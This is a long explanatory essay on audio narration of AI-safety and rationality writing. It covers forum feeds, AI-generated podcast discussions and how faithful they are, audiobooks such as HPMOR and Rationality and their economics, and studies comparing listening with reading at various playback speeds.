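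The chapter list for Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has 55 entries, including one for an image. It keeps the report's section numbers, down to "4.3.1.2 Problems with search", so listeners can see which parts belong together. The flat lists in LessWrong's episode notes don't show this. Human producers also make mistakes. Carlsmith's list has an entry called "Marker 53" and one of Radio Bostrom's lists has a "Marker 17", both apparently default names that nobody replaced after editing.

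Narrators have to choose between keeping an author's technical terms and making them easier to follow by ear. Carlsmith writes "PS-alignment", where PS stands for power-seeking. Reading out the letters keeps his wording, but "power-seeking alignment" is easier to recognise two hours in. The superposition paper mentions ReLU networks without explaining them, and a narrator who stopped to define ReLU, a simple function inside many neural networks, would be adding to the text. A course can explain such terms elsewhere in the syllabus, but that doesn't help a podcast listener who comes across the episode by chance.

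### Institutes and newsletters

Research organisations used to depend on forum voters or course organisers to get their work into audio, but several now have their own feeds. In the summer of 2026, TYPE III AUDIO's front page showed three recent Redwood Research episodes from a four-week period. They included an argument that swarms of AI agents were starting to pose an indirect risk of takeover, and another that the best current alignment assessments are not strong evidence against misalignment.

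Two weekly newsletters, *ChinAI* and *Sentinel Minutes*, came out on the same three Mondays in August, with *ChinAI* reaching its 372nd issue on the 24th. Quick synthetic narration suits both because a weekly roundup loses much of its value within days. Together with Redwood, they released at least eight episodes between 10 and 27 August. LessWrong's larger feed probably releases that many in a day or two, so someone could follow all three smaller feeds and still have time for other podcasts.

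The front page shows no dates for the feeds of Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, so it is unclear how often they are updated. BlueDot also recorded, for the biosecurity readings, Epoch's article on whether AI companies' tests really measure the risk of biological weapons.

Some authors preferred a synthetic voice from the start. The blog *Planned Obsolescence*, for example, has AI-narrated audio, which AISafety.info lists in *What are some good podcasts about AI safety?*

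### Machine-made discussions of papers

NotebookLM, Google's research tool, lets listeners choose a text themselves instead of relying on what others have chosen to narrate. According to *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), Google added the podcast feature in September 2024. A user uploads a paper, and a language model writes a conversation about it for two synthetic hosts. They introduce the topic, discuss the key points and explain terms, and one host often questions the other. Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* put the usual length at around ten minutes.

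*PaperWave* (Yahagi, Chujo and colleagues, 2024) turned papers into interviews between a host and the paper's author. In its example, a language model wrote the lines for a guest with a real researcher's name, so listeners could easily mistake an invented answer for something the researcher had said.

Unlike a narrator, the model cuts material and writes every sentence. For example, Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on the idea that some future invention might devastate civilisation by default, takes two and a half hours to hear in full. Curio's recording of the version Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe adapted for *Aeon* magazine takes 23 minutes. A ten-minute discussion would have to be less than half that length, and nobody who knows the argument would choose what to cut.

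A full reading includes the paper's definitions, objections and hedges in their original order. A discussion gives the listener a rough idea of the subject and may lead them to read the original. It is also much harder to check than a narration, which the listener can follow in the text. To check a remark in a discussion, the listener has to search the whole paper for something that may not be there.

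Early tests relied on people's impressions. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) reported in June on NotebookLM podcasts made from ten papers in a nursing journal. The papers' authors judged the podcasts, and half thought the hosts were human. This suggests the voices were convincing, but it doesn't measure the podcasts' accuracy.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators* (Yasuhara, Kasai and colleagues, 2026), six doctors rated Japanese episodes based on two papers about medical teaching. All six gave 2 or 3 out of 3 for production and for usefulness. The three with degrees in medical education gave slightly lower ratings, and their feedback included a warning that people who knew the field might find the content oversimplified. The voices also mispronounced some specialist terms, including the Japanese word for reflection, the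 subject of one of the papers.

A much larger test appeared in July 2026. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, collected 1,500 documents, 300 from each of five fields, and had five language models write podcast scripts for a host and an expert. GPT-4o then rated every turn in the conversation from 1, for nothing the document supports, to 5, for full support. A script's score is the average of its turns:

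> f = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

Here m is the number of turns and each r is one turn's rating. GPT-4o's scripts had the highest average, 3.89. Across all the models, policy documents scored highest, at 4.05, and academic papers lowest, at 3.38. The academic papers came from an online archive where AI researchers publish much of their work, so their score is the most relevant to AI safety.

A model may rate its own work too highly, so Dutta and colleagues had a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, repeat some of the ratings. Qwen also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own. Ten people rated 328 turns, and their scores had a correlation of 0.63 with GPT-4o's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The automatic ratings are therefore good enough to compare groups of scripts, but any single rating could be quite inaccurate.

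The average also doesn't show how serious the errors are. A ten-turn script with nine perfect turns and one complete invention scores 4.6, well above the best model's average, even if the invention concerns the paper's main result. True statements can also get low ratings. Dutta and colleagues cite a NotebookLM discussion of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, in which the hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. This is true, but the paper doesn't mention ChatGPT, which didn't exist in 2017. The remark is harmless there, but in a discussion of a safety experiment, a listener might credit the researchers with a conclusion that the model had added.

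These scores probably understate the quality of current tools. GPT-4o was two years old in July 2026, and the study rated written scripts from general models, using NotebookLM only as an example. But no newer test on this scale shows how much has changed.

Dutta and colleagues also trained a small model to flag unsupported turns while a script was being written, and had the original model rewrite each flagged turn using only the document. GPT-4o's average score rose from 4.2 to 4.4 on 20 documents from the original five fields, and from 4.0 to 4.4 on 20 from unrelated areas. The detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was about 67 per cent on unsupported turns, so a fair number of them would still have reached the listener.

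Some publishers don't make it clear that these discussions are synthetic. In WisBlawg's *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works* (2025), a legal scholar describes a podcast that Academia.edu made from one of the scholar's articles. The announcement email disclosed the use of AI, but the audio did not, and introduced its host as Richard Price, the company's chief executive. The scholar found that NotebookLM's version of the same article covered all the major themes, though most listeners would not be able to judge that.

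## Audiobooks on AI risk and rationality

Most audiobooks on AI risk and rationality are made by either community members or commercial publishers. Community members record free online texts, usually with little or no funding. Publishers buy the audio rights to a new book, hire a narrator and sell the recording through shops such as Amazon's Audible. The longest community recordings are of Eliezer Yudkowsky's work and run up to 90 hours.

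### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

Yudkowsky finished *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a book-length fan fiction, in 2015. Its Harry Potter approaches magic as a scientist would. Many chapters illustrate an idea about reasoning, and some are named after one, such as "The Planning Fallacy" and "Bayes's Theorem".

Eneasz Brodski recorded the story as a podcast while Yudkowsky was still writing it. The launch post, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality Podcast*, promised a chapter every Wednesday. According to HPMOR Podcast's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the complete audiobook lasts 67 hours and more than 100 people helped make it. The site credits voices and sound effects, so it is closer to a radio play than to Perrin Walker's readings of forum posts. Better versions later replaced some early episodes, but the old ones are still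 online with a warning that they are "bad".

Listeners disagreed about the recording. A 2016 review preserved by Chartable called the production very professional. In 2023 a LessWrong user wrote that several friends might enjoy the story but couldn't get past the narration. The user mostly agreed with them, but found that playing it at 1.5 times normal speed helped.

As of 2025, the EA Forum user who wrote *Why not ask Eneasz?* knew of no grant to Brodski for the recording. The user had proposed paying him retroactively, since funders can judge a finished project more easily than a plan. One commenter suggested offering Brodski $10,000 for 5 per cent of the credit for the podcast's good effects. That would value all of the credit at $200,000, but the commenter gave no basis for the figure.

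Jack Voraces, a professional audiobook narrator, began a second free version in August 2021, reading the chapters live on the chat service Discord on Monday evenings (Voraces, 2021). Podium Entertainment's *Jack Voraces* gives its length as 90 hours, a third longer than Brodski's. At the $500 an hour that the EA Forum once paid for human narration, it would have cost $45,000. Voraces did not intend to profit from it, but the episode notes link to his paid work on Audible, so it may have been good advertising.

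His feed has 137 episodes and three million downloads, or about 22,000 an episode. The audience is probably smaller than the total suggests, because one person who downloads every episode adds 137 to it. Podnews lists an average rating of 4.5 from 959 ratings for *Harry Potter and The Methods of Rationality Audiobook*.

Yudkowsky gave Voraces permission, but that could cover only Yudkowsky's own writing. The characters and setting are J.K. Rowling's, so either recording would be risky to sell.

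In the comments on TYPE III AUDIO's 2023 LessWrong announcement, somebody asked whether anyone had tried to narrate HPMOR with AI. The reply put the story at about 4.4 million characters and the cost with ElevenLabs at $800 to $1,000. At the company's price then, the speech alone would have cost slightly less:

> 4.4 million characters × $180 per million characters = $792

At the November 2026 price of $80 per million characters for ElevenLabs' v4, the same text would cost $352. Neither figure includes corrections, and the reply warned that HPMOR has many specialist terms. At 60,000 characters an hour, the recording would last about 73 hours. Paying someone $30 an hour to check it once would cost about $2,200, far more than generating the speech.

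A fan used a full cast of ElevenLabs voices to narrate a later work of fiction that Yudkowsky wrote with a co-author. In the comments on *Project Lawful Audiobook*, one listener said they couldn't read the original because it shows the same character with different faces. The audiobook gives each character one voice, which made the story easy to follow. Audio rarely fixes a problem with the written version of a forum post, as it did here.

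### The Sequences

LessWrong's essays were on sale as audio almost nine years before the Nonlinear Library began. On 3 December 2012, *LessWrong podcasts* (Louie, 2012) announced a partnership with Castify, a company that had professional readers record blogs. The partnership started with "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", one of the main parts of Yudkowsky's Sequences.

Castify charged $4.99 for 29 articles but called this a subscription and limited the time for downloading them. A commenter on *LessWrong podcasts* pointed out that people would compare a "subscription" with Spotify, which offered far more for five euros a month, while 29 articles to buy and keep for $4.99 sounded like a bargain. Castify changed the wording and dropped the limit. It also planned a monthly subscription to new promoted posts and later released some of them as audio, about a decade before LessWrong's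 free podcast of curated posts.

Castify had auditioned LessWrong users before choosing a professional actor. Rick_from_Castify, who spoke for the company on the forum, thought this made a big difference to listeners. Castify would not release its recordings under a share-alike licence, which lets anyone copy a work and pass it on under the same terms. Rick said everyone would then share the recordings for free and the company would have no business. TYPE III AUDIO avoided this problem by charging publishers instead of listeners.

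In 2015 MIRI published the Sequences as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, with 333 posts in 26 sequences. Castify agreed to produce the official audiobook, which it expected to last more than 35 hours. In *Kickstarting the audio version of the upcoming book “The Sequences”*, Castify asked people to buy copies in advance so that it would not be "stuck with a large production cost and no revenue".

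The finished audiobook of Yudkowsky's *Rationality* (2015) ran to more than 51 hours, according to Castify's *Audio version of Rationality*. George Thomas narrated it. Perrin Walker, writing as Solenoid, called the audiobook "a pretty staggering achievement". Audible now sells it for $29.95 and credits two more narrators, Robert DeRoeck and Aaron Silverbook.

Two volunteers, Walter and James, started another reading of *Rationality*, chapter by chapter, as a podcast. In a final notice on its page, they said they were ending the project because of the politics of the rationality community.

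### Publishers' audiobooks and audio rights

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that the race to create superhuman AI has put humanity on a path to extinction. Hachette Audio released the American audiobook, narrated by Rafe Beckley, on 16 September 2025 at $24.99, compared with $14.99 for the ebook and $30 for the hardcover. AudioFile's review (2025) praised Beckley's calm, determined reading as a counterpoint to the book's alarming message.

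Publishers can buy audio rights separately for each territory. Penguin Audio released the recording of Yudkowsky and Soares' book in Britain, where the copyright notice lists the two authors as copyright holders of the text and Penguin as copyright holder of the recording. A fan who put a free reading of the whole book online would need permission from whoever controls the audio rights, even if the authors approved. MIRI holds the rights to both the text and the recording of *Rationality*, so it could release a new version without asking a publisher.

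Other books on AI risk are mostly about twice as long. The lengths below come from Audible, except for the first, which is AudioFile's.

| Book | Narrator | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Rafe Beckley | 6 h 15 min |
| *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom | Napoleon Ryan | 14 h 17 min |
| *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell | Raphael Corkhill | 11 h 38 min |
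| *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian | Brian Christian | 13 h 33 min |

Christian is the only author here who read his own book, though this is common among bestsellers. Five of the top seven nonfiction titles in Canadian Press' *US-Audiobooks-Top-10* (2025) were read by their authors. The list was published a week after Yudkowsky and Soares' *If Anyone Builds It* came out, and the book was not in the top eight.

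The book did better in print. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that it reached seventh place on the New York Times list for print and ebook nonfiction and eighth on the hardcover list. Neither list counts audiobooks, so the rankings don't show how many people listened. Publishers seldom release audio sales for a single title, and sales would miss people who borrowed the recording from a library. This makes the audience for Voraces' free HPMOR easier to estimate than that of a book from a major publisher.

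### Notes, diagrams and supplements

An audiobook sold as unabridged can still leave things out. Audible lists Robert Sapolsky's *Determined*, a book about free will, as unabridged, but one listener titled their review "Abridged - no Appendix!" A review of *The Book of Why*, a book about cause and effect, is titled "Great book! Not a great audiobook." This may be because the book relies on diagrams.

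Castify left five math-heavy essays out of the audiobook of *Rationality* because they "didn't make for good listening". Every purchase included the ebook, where listeners could find the missing essays. This was better than a spoken note that something was missing. Commercial publishers often supply a PDF of the figures instead, but listeners can't look at a PDF or an ebook while driving.

Online supplements pose a similar problem. MIRI published discussion questions for reading groups on *If Anyone Builds It* on its website, but someone who finishes the audiobook on a walk has to remember to look for them later.

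### Synthetic narration reaches the shops

For years, authors could use software to produce an audiobook cheaply but had trouble selling it. Audible's marketplace for independent authors required human narrators unless Audible agreed otherwise. Apple started selling books with synthetic narration in January 2023. In February 2025, Spotify began accepting audiobooks made with ElevenLabs' voices, with a label telling listeners that the voice was digital. That May, Audible announced synthetic narration for selected publishers.

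At $500 an hour, human narration of a book as long as *Rationality*, which runs 51 hours, would cost $25,500. The publisher would have to sell about 850 copies at $29.95 to recover that, even if the retailer took no cut. ElevenLabs' v4 would cost about $245, which nine sales would cover. A publisher in Castify's position would no longer need a Kickstarter to pay for narration, though it would still have to pay for corrections.

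Being on Audible matters because many listeners won't buy audiobooks elsewhere. Commenters repeatedly asked Castify for an Audible edition, and at least one was waiting for it before buying. Gergely Orosz, who self-published a career guide for programmers, objected to Audible's treatment of authors but still put his audiobook there because most of his readers preferred it, as he explained in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Why my new audiobook “The Software Engineer's Guidebook” is everywhere except on Audible*.

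An author with enough fans can release an audiobook without Audible. The novelist Cory Doctorow raised about $276,000 for one by crowdfunding, according to Publishers Weekly's *Audiobooks Without Audible*. He spent three 14-hour days emailing about 14,000 people who had written to him, and few writers on AI safety have that many correspondents.

Giving the audiobook away is simpler. In *Download Tyler Cowen's GOAT*, the economist offers a free audiobook read by an AI copy of his own voice. It is available as a YouTube video and as files for audiobook players, alongside the written text. Cowen didn't need a shop's approval or a studio. An author who has sold the audio rights to a publisher generally can't give the audiobook away like this.

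Narrators and their allies have objected to synthetic audiobooks on several grounds. When Apple introduced its service, the literary agent Carly Watters said there was "so much value in the narration and the storytelling" and that customers didn't want to listen to synthetic narration. File 770's *Pixel Scroll 1/10/23* (2023) reprinted her remarks from the Guardian. The praise for *Project Lawful Audiobook* shows that some listeners want synthetic narration, though people who disliked the voices were unlikely to comment. For a book with a small audience, the realistic alternative to a synthetic audiobook may be no audiobook.

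Another objection is about consent. In 2023 narrators found that their contracts with the distributor Findaway allowed Apple to use their recordings to train its software. The companies stopped using union members' recordings for this purpose after the union complained. A company can avoid this objection by paying narrators who agree to have their voices copied, and Cowen avoided it by copying his own voice.

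The objection that synthetic voices take work from human narrators is harder to answer. Narrators lose nothing when a book would otherwise have had no recording, but a publisher that could afford a human narrator may also choose the software. The saving matters more to a nonprofit with a few hundred listeners than to a publisher hoping for a bestseller, so human narrators are likely to lose the small commissions first.

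### How books and feeds find listeners

Soares explained in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* why publishers try to concentrate sales in a book's first week. Preorders count towards that week's sales, which determine the book's place on the bestseller lists. Early orders also affect how many copies the publisher prints and how prominently shops display them. His publishers told him that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the lists and that 20,000 would be a big deal. On release day, MIRI urged supporters to read the book, review it and perhaps buy a few copies as Christmas gifts.

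A new podcast episode needs no such campaign, but it mainly reaches existing subscribers. An audiobook shop can show a book to people who haven't heard of it. For example, Audible's page for *Rationality* recommends *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and several popular books unrelated to AI.

Brodski's HPMOR came out weekly as a podcast, and the site later offered the whole story as a single download. The feed then carried other material, including HPMOR Podcast's *We Want Mor*, in which two hosts discuss the story chapter by chapter. This gives existing subscribers a reason to stay, but newcomers are better off downloading the story than scrolling back to chapter 1.

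The evidence that audiobooks bring people into the community is mostly anecdotal. When Nonlinear launched its library in 2021, it wrote that many people had become involved in effective altruism by bingeing the HPMOR audiobook, and cited a meme. The user who proposed a grant for Brodski wrote that they finished the book mostly because of his production. In 2014, a listener wrote on the HPMOR Podcast site that they had first heard most of the story through the podcast and had played every episode several times.

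The most informative account is a reply to *Why not ask Eneasz?* from someone who found effective altruism through HPMOR and then LessWrong. They listen to nearly all their books and might not have read HPMOR without an audio version. Most such accounts leave out what the person would otherwise have done. However, the commenter describes joining effective altruism and doesn't mention working on AI safety.

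## What listeners take in compared with readers

When Nonlinear estimated the value of its library in 2021, it counted a commuter who heard a report as equal to a person who read it. Psychologists have compared listening with reading in dozens of experiments and found almost no difference on plain questions about a text's contents. Readers seem to do better than listeners when they have to work something out for themselves, as they often must to follow arguments about AI.

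Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants, including children and adults. Overall, readers scored 0.07 standard deviations higher than listeners, a gap small enough to be due to chance. (Standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary.) In Tech & Learning's *Listen Without Guilt*, Clinton-Lisell called listening "not at all cheating".

### Where readers do better

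That overall figure combines several kinds of question. Readers and listeners did almost equally well on literal questions, which ask only for something stated in the text (a gap of −0.01). Readers did better on questions about general understanding (0.15) and better still on questions that required an inference (0.36). With a gap of 0.36, a typical reader would score higher than about 64 per cent of listeners, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

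Suppose an author writes that a model behaved well in every safety test, and mentions ten minutes later that the model can usually tell a test from real use. A literal question is about one of those facts, but an inference question, such as how reassuring the tests are, can't be answered well without connecting the two. A reader who reaches the second fact can glance back at the first, while a listener has to remember it or stop what they are doing and rewind.

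*Converging Development of English as Foreign Language Listening and Reading Comprehension Skills* outlines one theory, that listeners are at a disadvantage when recognising words because sound fades within seconds, while readers can always go back. On this theory, listeners and readers draw inferences in the same way, but a listener who has missed a sentence has less to draw them from.

Clinton-Lisell's results fit this explanation. Readers who set their own pace outperformed listeners by 0.13. When experimenters controlled the pace, the estimate favoured listening by 0.32, though that could be chance. The self-paced result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), so the support is modest.

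*Text Comprehension Across Print and Audio* (Singh, 2023) describes an experiment closer to forum narration. Singh gave 130 undergraduates passages of about 1,200 words from Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, which argues from statistics and scholarly research. Each student read one passage on a screen and listened to another from the commercial audiobook, then answered questions about each.

| Task | After reading | After listening |
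|---|---|---|
| Recalling details | 69% | 68% |
| Drawing inferences | 64% | 62% |
| Stating the main idea | 55% | 46% |
| Gain in vocabulary | 13 points | 5 points |

The gap on inferences that Clinton-Lisell found hardly appears here. Instead, readers did better on the tasks where students had to write their own answers. The recall and inference questions were multiple-choice, which may have helped listeners recognise a point they couldn't have put into words. Singh suggests that the main idea was hard to find because Pinker builds it from several lines of evidence, which the student has to follow and combine. Many posts about AI risk also build their main idea this way.

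The result for the main idea is fragile, however, because it rests on one question per passage and Singh's significance test looked only for an advantage to reading. A test for a difference in either direction would put the result right at the usual threshold for significance. *Reading by Ear or Eye*, which also used excerpts from Pinker's book to compare audio with paper, reports preliminary results showing no difference in comprehension. The best predictor of a student's score was how much they already knew about the topic.

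Singh's students could rewind the audio but rarely did, averaging 0.17 times per passage. When reading, they scrolled back once on average. Scroll counts also leave out most of the times readers look back, since they can reread the previous line without scrolling.

The listeners who would gain most from rewinding may not be the ones who do it. Sweeney (2018) found signs that learners with average comprehension used the navigation controls in an audio text most. The strongest listeners presumably had little need to go back, and the weakest may not have noticed that they had missed something, or may have given up. A LessWrong user suggested that TYPE III AUDIO mark section headings on the player's timeline, which would at least make it easier to find the right place.

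These tests measure whether people understood and remembered a text, but a reader of an argument also has to judge it. AudioAZ's *Is reading always better for your brain than listening to audiobooks* describes an experiment in which people reasoned more intuitively about problems they heard and more deliberately about problems they read. If that holds for longer texts, a listener could follow every step of an argument and still be less likely than a reader to notice a flaw in it. The article gives too little detail to show how large the effect was.

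### Wandering minds and busy hands

Singh also recorded the students on video. They yawned more than twice as often while listening as while reading, ate or drank nearly twice as often, and shifted their bodies about three times as often. Listening took 45 per cent longer, which explains some but not most of the increase. In later interviews, students described looking at their hands or playing with a cat while listening.

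Fidgeting is indirect evidence of mind-wandering, because a person can fidget and still pay attention. Singh thinks some students may have fidgeted to stay alert. But the students also enjoyed listening less, rating it 47 out of 100 compared with 59 for reading. People who subscribe to a feed have chosen to listen, so they probably start out more interested than students working for course credit.

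In *The effect of video playback speed on learning and mind wandering* (2023), faster lecture videos seemed to reduce mind-wandering, possibly because they left less time for it. This may partly explain why younger adults remembered about as much at higher speeds. Older adults' minds wandered less to begin with, and their test scores generally fell when the video sped up.

Most forum listeners do something else while they listen. In *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions on the Comprehension of Audio* (2024), Chen, Kumar and colleagues interrupted students with phone calls, text messages and email notifications. The interruptions did not lower test scores at normal or double speed.

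That is encouraging, but a notification on a computer is a poor stand-in for driving. A driver dealing with a difficult junction may miss half a minute of an argument because the narration keeps playing. Folding laundry takes much less thought, so the same narration could work well for one listener and badly for another. An author can't know which premise a driver missed.

### The time saved by faster playback

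Nonlinear treated listening at two to three times normal speed as ordinary. It complained that text-to-speech apps went no higher than 2x, and that their voices were so slow that 2x was really about 1.75x. Students mostly reported lower speeds when Murphy's team at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked 123 of them how they usually watched recorded lectures. Sixty per cent chose 1.5x, 23 per cent 2x and 3 per cent 2.5x.

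TYPE III AUDIO estimates that an hour of narration contains about 9,000 words, or 150 a minute. Singh's students read at about 216 words a minute. At those rates, a 9,000-word post takes about an hour to hear and about 42 minutes to read.

| Method | Words per minute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Listening at normal speed | 150 | 60 minutes |
| Listening at 1.5x | 225 | 40 minutes |
| Reading | 216 | 42 minutes |
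| Listening at 2x | 300 | 30 minutes |
| Listening at 3x | 450 | 20 minutes |

Singh's fastest group of readers, who did poorly on the tests, would finish the post in 35 minutes, and the slowest group would need 50. All of these times are estimated from reading speeds on passages that took a few minutes to read, and few people could keep up the same pace through a long technical post.

Listening becomes quicker than reading at a little over 1.4x. *Learning in double time* (Murphy, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) cites older research suggesting that people start to understand less of purely spoken material at around 275 words a minute, about 1.8x for a typical narration. If both figures are right, only speeds between about 1.4x and 1.8x save time over reading without a loss of understanding. Someone who is walking the dog couldn't read anyway, so they can play the post at normal speed.

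### What faster playback costs

Murphy and colleagues had 231 students watch two lectures, one on valuing property and the other on the Roman Empire. Each student watched at one of four speeds, without pausing or taking notes. They took one test straight afterwards and another after at least a week. A separate group answered the same questions without seeing the lectures and got 41 per cent right.

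| Playback speed | First test | Later test | Later lead over non-watchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 65% | 59% | 18 points |
| 1.5x | 60% | 54% | 13 points |
| 2x | 62% | 53% | 12 points |
| 2.5x | 55% | 50% | 9 points |

Only the difference between normal speed and 2.5x was statistically significant. Murphy and colleagues concluded that watching at up to 2x reduces learning very little. But each group had fewer than 60 students, so a small loss could have gone undetected. Taken at face value, the later test's figures show that students who watched at double speed kept two-thirds of the lecture's benefit in half the time.

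In a second experiment, students who watched a lecture twice at double speed learned no more than those who watched once at normal speed. Rewatching helped only if they did it just before the test. Someone who wants to remember an argument therefore gains little by playing it at 2x and using the time saved to hear it again straight away.

Students who watched at 2.5x, the highest speed, also misjudged how much they would remember. They expected to do worse on the immediate test, but wrongly thought they would remember as much as everyone else a week later. A listener who can follow a fast narration may assume they will remember it.

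Two meta-analyses from 2025 found larger losses. Moul (2025) reports in *Watching Videos At Higher Speeds May Save Time* that researchers combined 24 studies of lecture videos and found small losses at up to 1.5x and moderate to large ones above 2x. In an article for The Conversation, which ScienceAlert republished, the cognitive scientist Marcus Pearce converted the results into test scores. In a class with an average of 75 per cent and a typical spread of 20 points, playing the lecture at 1.5x would lower the average by 2 points, and 2.5x would lower it by 17.

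*Facilitating or hindering learning* (2025) covers 12 studies, most of them in Chinese. On average, faster playback lowered scores for remembering the material by 0.41 standard deviations and for applying it to new problems by 0.50. Learners also reported more mental effort at faster speeds. These averages may overstate the effects, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

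In one experiment in that review, Feng and colleagues found that students could watch easy material at 1.5x without losing anything, but remembered significantly less of difficult material at the same speed. A listener who uses one speed for every podcast may therefore do fine with a news roundup and badly with a paper on decision theory. TYPE III AUDIO's player saves the last speed used, which is convenient but makes it easier to play difficult material too fast.

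Nearly all this research used video, and slides can make up for words that go by too fast. Chen and colleagues did test audio alone and found no loss at up to 2.5x, contrary to the older limit of 275 words a minute, though they still advised against going above 2x. They also found that visual material, which podcast listeners don't have, was particularly useful at higher speeds.

Speed may also change how people judge what they hear. In *Effects of Playback Speed on Eye Movement Behavior During News Viewing*, viewers rated the credibility of news videos at 8.74 out of 10 at normal speed and 7.03 at double speed. If speeding up narration has the same effect, people listening at double speed might find an argument less convincing regardless of its quality. Regular fast listeners may get used to the sound, but Pearce says nobody yet knows whether practice reduces the effects on memory.

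### Synthetic and human voices

There is much less evidence on whether people learn more from a human voice than from a synthetic one. *How does our visual mind retain information through our ears* (Silveira, 2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Rodero and Lucas. In the experiment, people who heard stories from a human voice actor understood and remembered them better, enjoyed them more and formed stronger mental images than people who heard a synthetic voice.

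An actor can do more with a story than with a post on AI policy, so the gap is probably smaller for forum posts. Synthetic voices have also improved since 2021. But misplaced stress can make an argument hard to follow, as one LessWrong subscriber complained.

Fast playback may make even well-placed stress harder to hear. Silveira played part of a novel to 24 adults at normal speed, 1.4x or 1.8x. They answered factual questions about as well at the higher speeds, but their answers to questions that depended on the narrator's intonation suffered more. With so few people at each speed, this is only a hint, but it suggests that an expressive human narrator is worth less than they cost to someone who plays everything at double speed.

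### From students to forum listeners

Nobody appears to have tested what listeners to the Nonlinear Library, the forum feeds or the course recordings learn from them. TYPE III AUDIO's completion rates show at most how much of an episode people played.

The studies of students and short passages apply only partly to long narrations. A 1,200-word passage takes eight minutes to hear, while Perrin Walker's reading of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI takes more than three hours. Listeners to the report need to remember what a premise meant long after hearing it, so the disadvantage of not looking back could grow with length. The 24-study meta-analysis found no sign that fast playback was more harmful for longer lectures, but few lectures are as long as Carlsmith's report.

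Forum listeners also differ from students in ways that should help them. They choose the subject, can slow down or stop, and have often read a good deal about it already. Because topic knowledge mattered so much in *Reading by Ear or Eye*, a regular LessWrong reader may follow a narrated post on AI control quite easily. A newcomer also has to learn the vocabulary, which was one of the things Singh's students learned less of by ear.

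A forum could test this cheaply by giving half of a group of volunteers the text of a new post and the other half the narration, then asking everyone a week later to state the conclusion, the main premises and the weakest step. Asking for the weakest step would be the most useful part, since ordinary comprehension tests leave it out.

### People who would otherwise read little or nothing

For listeners with dyslexia, the relevant comparison is with their own reading rather than a fluent reader's. Georgiou, Martinez and colleagues (2022) combined 76 studies in *A meta‑analytic review of comprehension deficits in students with dyslexia* and found that people with dyslexia understood much less of what they read than others of the same age. The gap can be far smaller in listening. In *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language*, the listening task was the only one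 on which adults with and without dyslexia did not differ reliably. Those with dyslexia still scored slightly lower, possibly because they had to read the questions.

Forum users report the same kind of benefit. Under TYPE III AUDIO's LessWrong announcement, the user with failing sight said they had tried to convert web pages to audio themselves and had run into many of the problems the new narrations seemed to solve. For this user, a narration without the charts is still much better than a page they struggle to see.

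The benefit of audio is less straightforward for people with attention difficulties. The listener who could follow BlueDot's course recordings for eight hours a day wrote that moving their eyes along the words took effort, while understanding and thinking came easily, and suspected they had something close to ADHD. But Silveira cites research in which children and adults with ADHD still had trouble understanding what they heard, because they struggled to keep paying attention. Audio removes the work of scanning a page, which will help some of these people a great deal and others hardly at all.

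Audio may also suit some second-language readers. Two of the ten students Singh interviewed felt they understood more by listening, and neither had English as a first language.

The players on the forums' pages let people read and listen at once. Clinton-Lisell (2023), in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only*, found that doing both had no reliable comprehension benefit over reading alone for people who read at their own pace (a gain of 0.06 standard deviations). Doing both may help struggling readers, but there are too few studies to be sure.

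People whose hands or eyes are busy are probably the largest group of listeners who can't read at the time. One parent commented on Nonlinear's launch post that they listened to six forum posts at five in the morning while walking a baby to sleep. Another listener said the library had replaced almost all of their "more vapid listening". It is fair to compare these listeners with people who never came across the material. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, even students who watched at 2.5x speed scored 9 points higher on the later test than those who hadn't seen the lectures.

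Some people listen to texts they could easily have read. A LessWrong user wrote that they now prefer to hear nonfiction articles, and a commenter on Nonlinear's launch post did the vast majority of their reading by ear. If they would otherwise have read the same posts at a desk, they lose whatever readers take in and listeners miss. They could avoid much of this loss by opening the text for the few posts whose argument they want to check.

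## Who listens, how much, and which writing gains reach

Nonlinear launched its library arguing that audio could multiply the value of almost everything the community wrote. Whether it does depends on how many people listen to texts they would otherwise have missed, and the public data on this are incomplete.

### The argument from multiplied impact

Nonlinear's hypothetical example of a report that takes 100 hours to produce also includes promotion. The report is worth $1,000 for each relevant person who finishes it, and it is relevant to 1,000 of the 10,000 people in effective altruism. Its forum post gets 500 views, and a fifth of the viewers finish it. The researcher spends an hour posting links in Facebook groups, which brings in another 100 readers, and audio then adds 100 commuters.

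| Step | Hours of work so far | People who finish | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the report on the forum | 100 | 100 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Promote it for an hour | 101 | 200 | $200,000 | about $1,980 |
| Add audio | 101 | 300 | $300,000 | about $2,970 |

The example counts everyone who finishes the report among the 1,000 people it is relevant to. If the viewers were typical of the community, only ten of the first 100 would be among them, and the forum post would be worth $10,000. Readers partly solve this problem by clicking on titles that concern them. A podcast app plays whatever comes next, so each report is probably relevant to a smaller share of its listeners than of its readers.

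Allowing for commuters who would have read the report anyway, and for any difference between listening and reading, the value that audio adds is:

> listeners who finish × share who find it relevant × share who would not have read it × effect compared with reading × $1,000

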